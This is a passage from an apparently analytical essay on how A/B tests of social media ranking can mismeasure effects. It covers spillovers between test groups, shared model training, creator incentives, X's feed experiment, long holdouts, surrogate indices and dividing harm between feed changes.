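A platform could also stop leaks between groups by showing each group's viewers only posts from creators in the same group. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this restriction at Snap when every group had the same ranking. When they kept the share of viewers at 10 percent and cut the share of available creators from 70 percent to 10 percent, viewers spent 12.3 percent less time on new posts from accounts they had no connection with. In a smaller group, with 2 percent of viewers and 2 percent of creators, the loss was 29.8 percent.

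The losses were much smaller across the whole feed, and they affect two groups equally if both are sealed off to the same degree. But comparing such groups measures how a change works on a platform with far fewer posts, and it may work differently on the real one. Sealing off viewers and creators also doesn't stop a ranking model from learning from both groups' data.

### When the direction of the error is known

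Sometimes a user-level test is useful even with spillovers, because analysts know which way it errs. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander use a simple model,

Yᵢ = aᵢ + Bᵢ₁z₁ + Bᵢ₂z₂ + … + Bᵢₙzₙ

where Bᵢⱼ is the effect on person i of giving the change to person j. The total effect on person i is the sum of all the B terms. A user-level test captures only Bᵢᵢ, the effect of i's own version, and a cluster test captures the terms for people in i's cluster. If every term is positive, or every term is negative, the user-level test must understate the total effect, and the cluster test either understates it by less or gets no closer. Sharing on Kuaishou probably fits this case.

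When users compete for something scarce, the spillover has the opposite sign to the direct effect, so a test that randomizes individual users usually overstates the total effect. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment in which such spillovers made the estimate wrong by a factor of two. It also cites a simulation in which a test would overestimate the effect of a change to a marketplace's search results by 50 percent. Holtz and colleagues show that randomizing by cluster reduces the error in this case too.

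When a change has effects both between friends and between strangers, testing it on clusters can give a less accurate estimate than testing it on individual users. Suppose a change lowers a user's score by 1 point if they have it and by another 2 if their friends have it, but raises it by 2 if strangers have it, perhaps because angry strangers drive each other off the platform. The total effect is −1. A user-level test also gives −1, but only because the effects from friends and strangers happen to cancel. A test with perfect clusters of friends gives −3, because it includes the effect from friends but misses the effect from strangers, which raises scores equally in both groups.

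A biased estimate is often good enough for a company's decisions. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a booking site with a limited number of listings. If a change raises the chance of a booking however many listings are free, a user-level test overestimates the gain, but it doesn't raise the rate of false alarms, and it detects real gains more often than methods that correct the bias. If the change helps when many listings are free and hurts when few are, the same test can lead to very bad decisions. Even in the first case, the bias is a bigger problem for someone tracing a harm than for a manager deciding on a launch, because tracing a harm usually requires knowing its size as well as its direction.

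For polarisation, nobody has established even the signs, so the claim that user-level tests understate political harm remains a plausible guess.

Some outcomes, such as the result of a national election, are also shared by the whole country, which leaves no unaffected group to compare. A cluster test could show that a ranking change raised turnout by a percentage point in the towns that had it, and analysts could add up the extra votes. But if the change led a party to pick an angrier candidate, every town would get that candidate, and comparing towns would miss the effect.

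## Effects that pass through the ranking model and through creators

Two users who have never met can change each other's feeds, because the same model ranks posts for both. During a user-level test, companies normally train both versions of the model on everyone's past activity, as Oh, Youn and colleagues note in *BAFF* (2026). What people do with the new version therefore also affects what people with the old version see.

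### How a test changes its own control group

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment on a large recommendation system in which this happened. The experimenters changed one version of the system to recommend more newly published content, and people with that version consumed more of it. Their activity became training data about new content for both versions. People in the control group then began to consume more new content too, although their version's rules had not changed.

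Contact between friends in different groups can explain little of this, because the experimenters assigned whole countries to one version or the other. Cluster designs put people who interact with each other in the same group, but behavior in one group can still affect what the other group sees when the ranking model is trained on data from every country.

As with other spillovers, comparing the two groups subtracts whatever the model's learning adds to both, so the test understates how much a full launch would increase views of new content. Switching all users back and forth between versions wouldn't solve this, because a model trained on Monday's data still ranks Tuesday's posts.

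### When the worse version wins

Li and colleagues worked out when shared data leads a company to pick the wrong version. They treated each version as a *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. It has to balance *exploration*, trying options it has little data on, against *exploitation*, choosing whatever has done best so far.

A hypothetical feed has two kinds of video. Viewers like 50 percent of the cooking videos and 60 percent of the gardening videos. A *greedy* algorithm tries each kind once and from then on shows the kind with the higher average. One time in five, the first viewer likes the cooking video and the next dislikes the gardening one. The algorithm then shows cooking videos forever, because their average always stays above gardening's average of zero. A second algorithm works the same way but picks at random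 for 10 percent of views. It soon has enough data to favour gardening, but it keeps showing cooking videos 5 percent of the time.

| Likes per 1,000 views after the unlucky start | Running alone | Sharing data in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 500 | 600 |
| Exploring algorithm | 595 | 595 |

In the test, the greedy algorithm learns from the other algorithm's exploration without giving up any views to explore. It gets 5 more likes than the other algorithm, but on its own it would have gotten 95 fewer. Even if every other start went well, the greedy algorithm alone would average only 580.

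The general result uses *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. When a greedy algorithm runs alone for T rounds, its regret grows in proportion to T. When it shares data with a well-designed exploring algorithm, its expected regret stays below a constant, while the exploring algorithm's regret grows like the logarithm of T. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the test, even though it is worse when each runs alone. The gap between them also looks small in the test, since the logarithm of a million is only about 14.

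Shared data doesn't cause this reversal when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. That algorithm keeps showing poor options however much data it has, so the better algorithm still wins the test. The reversal is a risk when a change makes a ranking rely more heavily on what has already worked. A company that adopted a long series of such changes because each one won its test could end up with a feed that rarely tries anything new.

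The theory is much simpler than a real feed, and it assumes each algorithm starts with no data. A company that launched the greedy version would keep everything its model had already learned, so the losses would probably appear later, as new kinds of video arrived. By then it would be hard to trace the losses to the launch.

Li and colleagues propose a check that uses the gradual releases companies already run, in which the share of users with a new version rises in steps. If overall performance falls as more users get the apparent winner, the test may have picked the wrong version. The fall could happen because fewer users remain on the version that explores. The check takes little extra work, but like any before-and-after comparison, it can't rule out other changes over the same period as the cause.

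### Keeping the training data apart

A company can avoid the problem by training each version only on its own group's data. But if 1 percent of users have the new version, its model is trained on a hundredth of the data, and a good change may test poorly for that reason. Training the old version on an equally small group makes the comparison fairer, but both versions then rank worse than they would after a launch. For each concurrent test, the company also has to count likes separately for each group and may have to train and store two sets of neural networks.

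*Weighted training* uses everyone's data but weights each record by how likely it is to have come from a given version. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and new posts make up 30 percent of views in the treatment group and 20 percent in the control group. A view of a new post then has a 60 percent chance of coming from the treatment group, and a view of an older post has a 47 percent chance. If the company weights the pooled records by these chances, new posts make up 30 percent of the weighted total, as in the treatment group's own data.

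This helps less the more the versions differ, because the control group has no records of posts that only the new version shows. Another limitation, according to Oh and colleagues, is that the researcher who proposed the method had evaluated it only in simulations.

Researchers tested a compromise between fully shared and fully separate training data at Dable, a South Korean advertising company. The new model trains on a record from the old model only if the two would have made similar decisions. To judge this, the software checks how highly the new model would have ranked the ad that the old one chose, and how much less it would have bid to show that ad. In a live test, models trained this way stayed closer to an interference-free model on measures such as cost per click than models trained on fully shared or fully separate data did. But the best cut-offs for similarity depended on the setting,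 and the method relies partly on bids, which an ordinary feed doesn't have.

### The celebrity sleep reminders

A temporary change can also affect the ranking model after the company withdraws it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of users. Each user got at most one boosted reminder.

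The platform hoped to reduce late-night use, but it rose by 14.75 percent. Total use rose by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the ranking model had been showing many people less celebrity content than they wanted, so it had little data to learn that they wanted more. The reminders supplied that data, and the model then recommended more videos of related kinds.

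Some of the evidence fits this account well. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained a larger share of recommendations, while time spent on live streams, which the video ranking doesn't control, hardly changed. The account fits less well with the 7.28 percent rise in recommendations of gaming videos during the campaign, which exceeded the 4.86 percent rise for celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues also report that the share of celebrity videos rose most among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of them, but the differences between people with different levels of prior exposure were not statistically significant.

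The effect is also surprisingly large for one video of under thirty seconds, so the result needs replication. About 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. If the 2.18 percent is an average over everyone in the treatment group, each extra person who received a reminder spent about a quarter of an hour more on the app every day.

Luo and colleagues considered whether the boost had also affected the control group, either through the shared model or by making the reminders more popular, so that they ranked higher for everyone. They expected little of this because only a tenth of users had the boost, and it changed about 0.25 percent of the videos recommended to them. The platform also updated its models in batches, which delayed any effect on other users, and based each person's recommendations mainly on that person's own history.

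The small size of the change is a weak reason to expect little spillover, because the paper's main claim is that this change was enough to alter what treated users saw for weeks. The model's reliance on personal history is a better reason, since it explains how the model could learn a lot about treated users without changing much for others. Any remaining spillover would probably have made the two groups more alike, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds.

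If the explanation is right, anyone who inspected the platform's ranking rules in June 2022 would have found nothing unusual, because the boost had been removed and its effect remained only in what the model had learned.

### What creators choose to make

Creators also connect the two groups, because they usually make the same posts for everyone. Suppose a new ranking cuts the views of angry posts by a tenth. If 1 percent of users have the new ranking, someone who makes angry posts loses 0.1 percent of their views and has no reason to change. If everyone has it, they lose a tenth and may start posting something else. A small test misses this change in what creators post, and so would a perfectly accurate measurement of how current viewers react to existing posts.

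*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that changed how much toxic content people saw. It changed the feeds of only 1 percent of users, so effects on creators' incentives were negligible. The paper treats this as an advantage because it makes viewers' responses easier to isolate. However, it also means the result can't show what creators would do after a launch.

Companies have measured how creators respond to attention. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes a test on Facebook's News Feed in which extra distribution brought a random 2 percent of professional creators 26 percent more likes and 9 percent more comments. They posted only 0.19 percent more. A more responsive group increased its posting by about 1.5 percent, though that estimate was imprecise. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) reports a larger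 response at LinkedIn, where a ranking that accounted for how much feedback creators would receive increased the number of retained creators by 5.26 percent.

The small Facebook figure measures only how much creators post, so it doesn't show whether ranking changes what they post. Someone who gets 26 percent more likes on everything has little reason to change subject, but if only their angriest posts got more likes, they would have a good reason to write more of those, even if they posted no more often.

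### Assigning creators as well as viewers

To measure how creators respond to a change, such as a new way of promoting videos, a company can randomly assign the change to creators instead of viewers. But *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains that creators with the change and creators without it still affect each other. A promotion gives some creators views that others would have had, and viewers' reactions to promoted videos change how the system ranks other videos.

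Suppose two equal groups of creators share 100 views, 50 each. In a test, boosting one group changes the split to 60 and 40, and the boosted creators get 50 percent more views than the others. Launching the boost for everyone would return both groups to 50, so it would have no effect on views.

A *two-sided design* assigns both viewers and creators to groups. The strictest form isolates the groups from each other, as Snap did, so that creators compete only with others who have the same version. The benefit can be large. Shen and colleagues cite work on LinkedIn's advertising market, where competition for shared budgets had distorted estimates by up to 230 percent of the effect.

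Shen and colleagues attribute part of the viewing time that Snap lost in sealed groups to the smaller pool of posts. A viewer's best match among 1,000 posts is usually worse than the best among 10,000.

Whether a larger platform reduces this cost depends on how common exceptionally good matches are. Let n be the number of posts the system could show a viewer, and p the fraction that remains after sealing. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, in which exceptional matches are very rare, the expected quality of the best match falls by about

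ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577)

If match quality has a *heavy tail*, so that a few matches are far better than the rest, the loss is about

1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means that exceptional matches are more common. The second formula doesn't contain n, so a larger platform doesn't reduce the loss. The table shows the losses when a tenth of the posts remain. I chose α = 15 because it roughly reproduces Snap's 12.3 percent loss from a sevenfold cut in available creators.

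| Posts before sealing | Loss with an exponential distribution | Loss with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 14% |

Sealing also affects the creators the company wants to study. In the same model, average engagement with their posts falls by the same proportion, so they may post less for that reason alone. The comparison then shows how creators respond to a change when their audience is already less interested.

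Creators can also copy a successful format from someone in the other group, and no rule about viewers' feeds prevents this. To keep effects from spreading through the ranking model as well, the company would have to train a separate model for each group. It would then be running two small copies of its platform, possibly for many months while creators changed their habits.

### Switching ranking off

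Removing ranking shows why creators matter. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of an unnamed social media company describes an internal report that presented ranking as provably good. The company had switched off ranking for a small, random share of users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform, scrolled past more posts and engaged less with meaningful content.

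The former employee objects that ranking had already shaped what people posted. When an algorithm picks out the best posts, creators can publish many mediocre ones with little downside. If the algorithm is then turned off for a few users, those users see all the mediocre posts too. On a platform that had never had ranking, creators might not have made so many of them.

This is a good objection to the company's conclusion, but it doesn't establish that an unranked platform would be better. A feed in time order puts each new post at the top, so it also rewards frequent posting. Some rankings discourage it, as X's does by reducing the scores of further posts by the same author. Suppose a user's friends write 20 posts a day between them, and the brands the user follows write 100:

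| How brands respond if everyone's feed is in time order | Brand posts a day | Friends' share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| They don't change | 100 | 17% |
| They post less, because no algorithm picks out their best posts | 20 | 50% |
| They post more, to stay near the top | 200 | 9% |

A test on a few users always gives the result in the first row, because brands don't notice the test. The second and third rows are both plausible. Users could also unfollow brands that post too much, which would give brands a reason to post less.

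The test still shows how ranking affects someone who reads today's posts, which helps a person decide whether to switch ranking off. It could also indicate what the first weeks would be like if a company removed ranking for everyone, before creators adapted.

### The Australian option

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made an argument similar to the internal report's when Australia was considering a law that would let people opt out of recommendations. On 10 September 2026, he told journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50 percent on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. He said that posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

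Fifty percent is the top of a range, so the usual fall may be much smaller. But a fall is plausible, because the 2020 election experiment also found that people spent much less time on a chronological feed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that less scrolling might be good for society, and Constantin argues that Mosseri was describing a loss of engagement rather than harm to users. But Mosseri also cited satisfaction, which at least partly reflects users' interests. Constantin's better point is that Instagram's ranking had encouraged professional accounts to post so much, and switching it off doesn't immediately change their habits.

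Anika Wells, Australia's communications minister, also emphasised incentives, saying in a speech that platforms decide "what behaviors get rewarded" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). This claim is partly about how years of ranking have shaped what people post, so switching ranking off for a few users for a few weeks cannot test it.

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law firm Mallesons had noted that the September draft didn't directly include the choice of feed and that the government would apparently introduce it through a ministerial power. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the vote gave the minister that power and that the wider law has a 12-month transition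 period.

Under the government's plan, platforms would have to notify users and let them choose their default feed. Users could keep personalised recommendations or see posts from the friends and creators they follow, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). The plan doesn't require these posts to be in time order, so a platform might be able to rank them, putting friends above brands. Mosseri's figure for a chronological feed wouldn't measure how that ranking would affect engagement.

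How well a ranking-off test predicts the effects of the Australian plan depends partly on how many people opt out. If 2 percent do, creators will have little reason to change what they post, and a test on a few users would predict the effects on those who opt out fairly well. The prediction would still be imperfect, because people who choose to leave a ranked feed probably like it less than people whom a company removes from it at random. If 60 percent opt out, Australian news outlets and businesses may change what they post. Creators with mostly foreign audiences may not, so even a large response in Australia wouldn't show what would happen if the whole world opted out.

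Platforms could learn more by notifying a random half of users a few months before the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how being offered the choice affects people, including those who decline it. To see how creators respond, researchers would have to track posts from Australian accounts over a longer period and compare them with posts from similar accounts elsewhere. They may not have long, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

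## Effects that build up slowly or cannot be undone

Removing a feature may not undo its effects on long-time users, as in the Duolingo example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues. A short test can also miss effects that take months or years to appear.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a single study that tested switching feeds in both directions. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. When the study began, 76 percent were using the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one.

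The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, which produced two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | Chronological | Ranked |
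| People compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Change in political index | +0.12 SD | Under 0.02 SD, not significant |
| Change in engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD, not significant |
| Change in affective polarisation and partisanship | Not significant | Not significant |

The political index combined people's policy priorities with their views on the war in Ukraine and on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Higher scores meant more conservative views. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 25 percent considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

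The effects of switching the algorithm on and off very probably differ in size, although one result being significant and the other not doesn't prove this. If switching it off had exactly reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the actual result is nearly three standard errors away from that. The size of the effect of switching it on is less certain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. By the 2.8 rule, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.12 SD or more, so the true effect may well be smaller.

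Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes partly from the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, and so kept seeing their posts.

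Suppose a user follows 40 accounts that post equally often, and four of them belong to activists. Activists then supply 10 percent of her chronological feed. The algorithmic feed shows her six more activists' accounts, and she follows them all. If she goes back to the chronological feed, activists will supply 22 percent of it, because they now run ten of the 46 accounts she follows. An experiment that switched the algorithm off only at this point would show little effect.

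The data on feeds fit this explanation. After people had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. But only 599 participants supplied feeds at the end of the study, and only some of them had started on the chronological feed.

The experiment also doesn't show that following these accounts caused the change in people's opinions, or that the new opinions would last. The researchers never switched the algorithm on and then off again for a random group. Comparing such a group some weeks later with people who had stayed on the chronological feed would test path dependence directly.

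Participants had also chosen their own starting feed, so the two experiments cover different kinds of people. Those on the chronological feed were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who override a default may differ in ways that a survey doesn't measure. Many of the chronological-feed users had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it was X's default, so this was not a clean test of first exposure.

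About 85 percent of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those whose settings the researchers could check, 89 percent were on their assigned feed. Lapses would weaken both estimates, but they would explain the asymmetry only if people told to leave the ranked feed had lapsed much more often than the others.

The study is a good reason not to treat the 2020 election experiments as proof that Facebook's algorithm had never affected anyone's politics. But it provides no evidence that the algorithm had raised affective polarisation, the main outcome in that debate. On X, affective polarisation didn't measurably change even when people switched the algorithm on.

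### What remains after a change ends

Some effects disappear quickly. Spotify gave a random group of users personalised podcast recommendations, which greatly changed what they listened to. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that these effects shrank rapidly, and in some cases vanished, once the experiment ended. But the celebrity sleep reminders apparently affected people's recommendations for weeks. An effect is probably more likely to last if the change leaves something behind, such as a followed account, a habit or new training data.

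Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, a lasting effect they call *ads blindness*. A long user-level test can't easily measure this because showing more ads also changes the number of clicks immediately, and this immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. That variation can be larger than the slow change in habits the researchers want to measure.

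They solved this by adding a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same version again. Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months while the other sees the normal number. Both groups then see the normal number, and the first clicks on ads 9 times per 100 searches while the second clicks 10 times. Since both groups now see the same number of ads, the difference must come from what they saw before.

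A post-period gives no results until the test is over, so Google also used a second method. Each day, software drew a new random group from users who normally had the old version and gave them the new one for that day only. Analysts compared this group with people who had been using the new version for weeks. Both groups had the same version on the same day, so any difference again reflected which version they had used before. This let Google track changes in habits while the test was still running.

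In studies of ten changes to Google's ads system, people's willingness to click on ads gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, partly because of these studies.

The main weakness of Google's studies is that they tracked browser cookies rather than people. Anyone who deleted their cookies dropped out of the long-term group, so those who remained may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that ad quality predicted how clicking would change, which would be unlikely if the results came from differences between cookies. That is a reasonable answer, but the studies usually lasted only about three months, so they can't show whether the habits persisted for years.

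### How long a test needs to run

Most company tests are much shorter. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They put the typical length of a test between three days and three months. They also said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap halves every month, then after t months a test measures

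final effect × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

A two-week test would measure about 27 percent of the final effect, and a three-month test about 88 percent.

Some effects take a year or more to build up fully. The music service Pandora varied the number of ads heard by random groups of listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people. The group with the most ads heard 84 percent more per hour than the group with the fewest. A 10 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2 percent at first and by about 0.7 percent by the end of the experiment. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months.

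Most of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it. On days when people did listen, they listened for almost as long as before. This may be why the effect took so long to appear, since people may take months to drop a habit, much longer than they take to skip a song.

A test long enough for one outcome may be too short for another, because outcomes can settle at different speeds. In a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, listening took over a year to stabilise, but sales of paid subscriptions took less than six months, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*.

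Effects don't always grow. When Pinterest added notification badges, a 7 percent rise in daily users later shrank to 2.5 percent. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a Facebook experiment in which a browser extension hid 82 percent of the ads that people would have seen. Participants' active time rose by 6 percent over six weeks, and an index of engagement rose by 0.03 standard deviations. After nineteen weeks, the effect on the index was 0.02 standard deviations. However, nineteen weeks may have been too short to detect growth as slow as that seen at Pandora.

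A more serious problem arises when the early and late effects point in opposite directions:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | People used Facebook less | After a year, they used it more |
| Facebook weakened quality rules, including those against clickbait | After a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
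| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was up |

Workshop participants considered such reversals rare and thought that published accounts exaggerate them because a reversal makes a better story. Microsoft searched its experiments and found none in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But companies usually stop a test early if the results look bad, so they seldom learn whether those results would have improved. According to Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2022), Facebook discovered its own reversal only because staff had a hunch and kept the test running for a year.

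The workshop also named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. People tracing harm to a ranking decision are often asking about this kind of change, so the overall rarity of reversals is less reassuring in their case.

### Keeping people on an old version for years

The most direct way to measure a slow effect is a holdout. Facebook has run an unusually long one since 2013, in which a random 0.5 percent of users see no ads in their feeds. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

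When someone joins Facebook, software turns their user ID into a number using a *hash function*, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same ID. That number determines whether the person goes into the group that sees ads or the holdout group that doesn't, and the assignment never changes. New users enter both groups this way, so the holdout doesn't shrink as older members leave.

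Assigning people when they join also avoids the problem with removing a feature. People in the holdout have never seen an ad in their feeds, so comparing them with everyone else measures the effect of having ads at all. A holdout that begins years after a feature launched can't measure that effect.

The company then has to freeze the old version. This is easy when the old version just has no ads, but much harder when it is a ranking model. A fully frozen model will get worse with age because it isn't trained on new topics, while one that keeps training will change, and may train on data from people who have the new version. The company therefore has to decide which parts to hold constant. For example, engineers could freeze only the weight on comments to measure its effect while the rest of the system keeps improving.

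The version that everyone else has will also change. Facebook's ads changed a great deal between 2013 and 2022, so the experiment measures the effect of ads as they developed, not of the ads Facebook showed in 2013.

Engineers must also maintain the old version. Sigerson and colleagues report that because of this burden, companies usually reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. The results of these holdouts may not apply to the thousands of smaller decisions companies make each year.

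Dropout can make a harmful change look beneficial. Suppose a platform tests extra ads on 100 people. Ninety tolerate the ads and listen for 20 hours a month, while the other ten would normally listen for 10 hours but quit because of the ads. Those who remain average 20 hours, compared with 19 in a similar control group where nobody quits, so the ads appear to increase listening. If analysts count the people who quit as listening for zero hours, the test group's average falls to 18.

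A company can do this for listening because it knows that people who quit listened for zero hours. But people who leave a platform can still be lonely or politically hostile, so researchers would have to keep surveying them to measure those outcomes. In the Facebook experiment with the browser extension, more than half of each group remained after nineteen weeks, and dropout was similar across groups, so the groups could still be compared. Few such studies, though, would have many participants left after several years.

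People in a holdout may also encounter the new version, for example through a second account or a friend's phone. Members of Facebook's no-ads group could still see some ads outside the feed. Pandora varied ads only in its mobile app, which accounted for about 80 percent of listening, so people who also listened elsewhere got a weaker treatment. Such contamination usually makes the two groups more alike, which hides part of the effect.

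In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,083 people from the two groups, with and without ads, whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum. Some of the offers were real. The estimated typical price was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. This difference was not significant, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was $3.18. Years of ads therefore seem to have had little effect on how much people valued Facebook, though a difference of a few percent could have gone unnoticed. People without ads were also somewhat more likely to answer the survey (3.1 percent against 2.4 percent), and weighting the answers may not have fully corrected for this.

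Even this holdout doesn't measure the total effect of advertising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that if Facebook showed no ads to anyone, the products on sale, their prices and the content on Facebook might all change.

### Predicting years from weeks

Companies rarely want to wait years before launching a change, so they often use surrogates, which are short-term measurements that stand in for a long-term outcome. Analysts use past data to learn how the surrogates predict that outcome, then run a short test and use its measurements to predict the change's long-term effect.

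Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the method formally. Let S be a user's short-term measurements, X what the company knew about the user beforehand, and Y the long-term outcome. The *surrogate index* is the average long-term outcome in the past data among people with the same S and X:

m(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Analysts calculate this index for everyone in the new test, and estimate the long-term effect as

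average of m(S, X) with the new version − average of m(S, X) with the old version

If the prediction is a simple weighted sum, analysts only have to multiply the effect on each surrogate by its weight. Suppose a company wants to know how a new ranking will affect the number of days a month that people use its app a year from now. In past data, each extra comment a week predicts 0.5 more days, and each extra post hidden predicts 0.8 fewer. In a two-week test, the new ranking leads people to write 0.4 more comments a week and hide 0.1 more posts. The predicted effect is

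0.5 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.12 days a month

This is correct only if the ranking affects long-term use entirely through comments and hidden posts, an assumption called *surrogacy*. It means that, among people with the same S and X, those with the new version must have the same long-term outcomes as those with the old one. The relationship between S and Y must also be the same in the new test as in the past data. Analysts can't check either condition from the short test and the past data alone, because neither includes both the change and its long-term outcome.

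Suppose the new ranking also shows people more clickbait. They click and comment as usual for the first two weeks, but gradually lose trust in the app and end up using it 0.3 fewer days a month. The true effect is 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18 days, so the estimate based on surrogates has the wrong sign. This seems to have happened in Facebook's test of weaker quality rules, where a prediction based on the extra posts people saw in the first month would have missed the later fall in activity.

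A permanent change is especially likely to break the assumption because, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, the change keeps affecting people after the short test has ended. What a user sees in the tenth month can influence whether they stay, whatever they did in the first two weeks.

Past data can also mislead because of confounding. People with a lot of free time may write more comments and stay on the app longer, but persuading a busy person to comment won't give them more free time. At Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary usage data suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment found that more ads increased them.

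Analysts can reduce this problem by instead using past experiments to learn how the short-term effects of changes relate to their long-term effects. But they need at least as many long experiments as they have surrogates, and few companies have enough. Chance can also create a false relationship. If one group happens to contain more heavy users, it will score higher in both the short and long term, even if the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's participants randomly into two halves and measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other.

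Surrogates have worked well in some tests. Athey and colleagues used six quarters of employment data to predict the effect of a job-training programme over nine years, and came close to the measured result. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix to predict average outcomes over 63 days. The prediction and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time.

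That figure makes the method look better than it is. Most of the changes had no significant effect, which makes agreement easy, and the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average that the method was supposed to predict. The surrogates identified 65 percent of the changes that proved beneficial after 63 days. They never recommended a change that proved significantly harmful, which matters more to a manager deciding what to launch. But these results come from two months of streaming and may not apply to several years of political argument.

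To build surrogates for political hostility, researchers would need data on what people did in their first weeks with a ranking and how hostile they were years later. Companies have plenty of data on early behavior, but their logs don't directly measure hostility. Surveying the members of a few long holdouts every year would begin to provide that measure, and would also show whether an early signal such as angry replies predicts anything about people's later politics.

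## Separating one decision from many others

Suppose a platform makes two changes to its feed. Change A gives comments more weight, and change B brings in posts from strangers. The table shows how many extra hostile posts an average user then sees each week:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0 | 1 |
| With A | 1 | 4 |

Each change adds 1 hostile post by itself, but together they add 4, because strangers' angriest posts attract the most comments. Removing either A or B from the finished feed would prevent 3 hostile posts. If we treat those 3 posts as each change's share of the harm, the shares add up to 6, more than the 4 posts the changes added together. The same method undercounted the harm from autoplay and the endless feed. Removing either one alone restored no sleep, so the shares added up to zero.

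Both 1 and 3 are correct measures of A's effect, taken against different feeds. A manager deciding whether to withdraw A today needs the figure of 3, while someone who wants to know what A did at launch, before B existed, needs the figure of 1. Experiments can establish either figure, but not how to split the 4 posts between A and B, because 2 of them appear only when both changes are present.

### Dividing the harm by convention

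The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a widely used rule for such splits in 1953. It adds the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and attributes to each change the harm that appears when it is added. A change's share is the average of these amounts over all the orders.

| Order | Harm added by A | Harm added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 1 | 3 |
| B first, then A | 3 | 1 |
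| Average | 2 | 2 |

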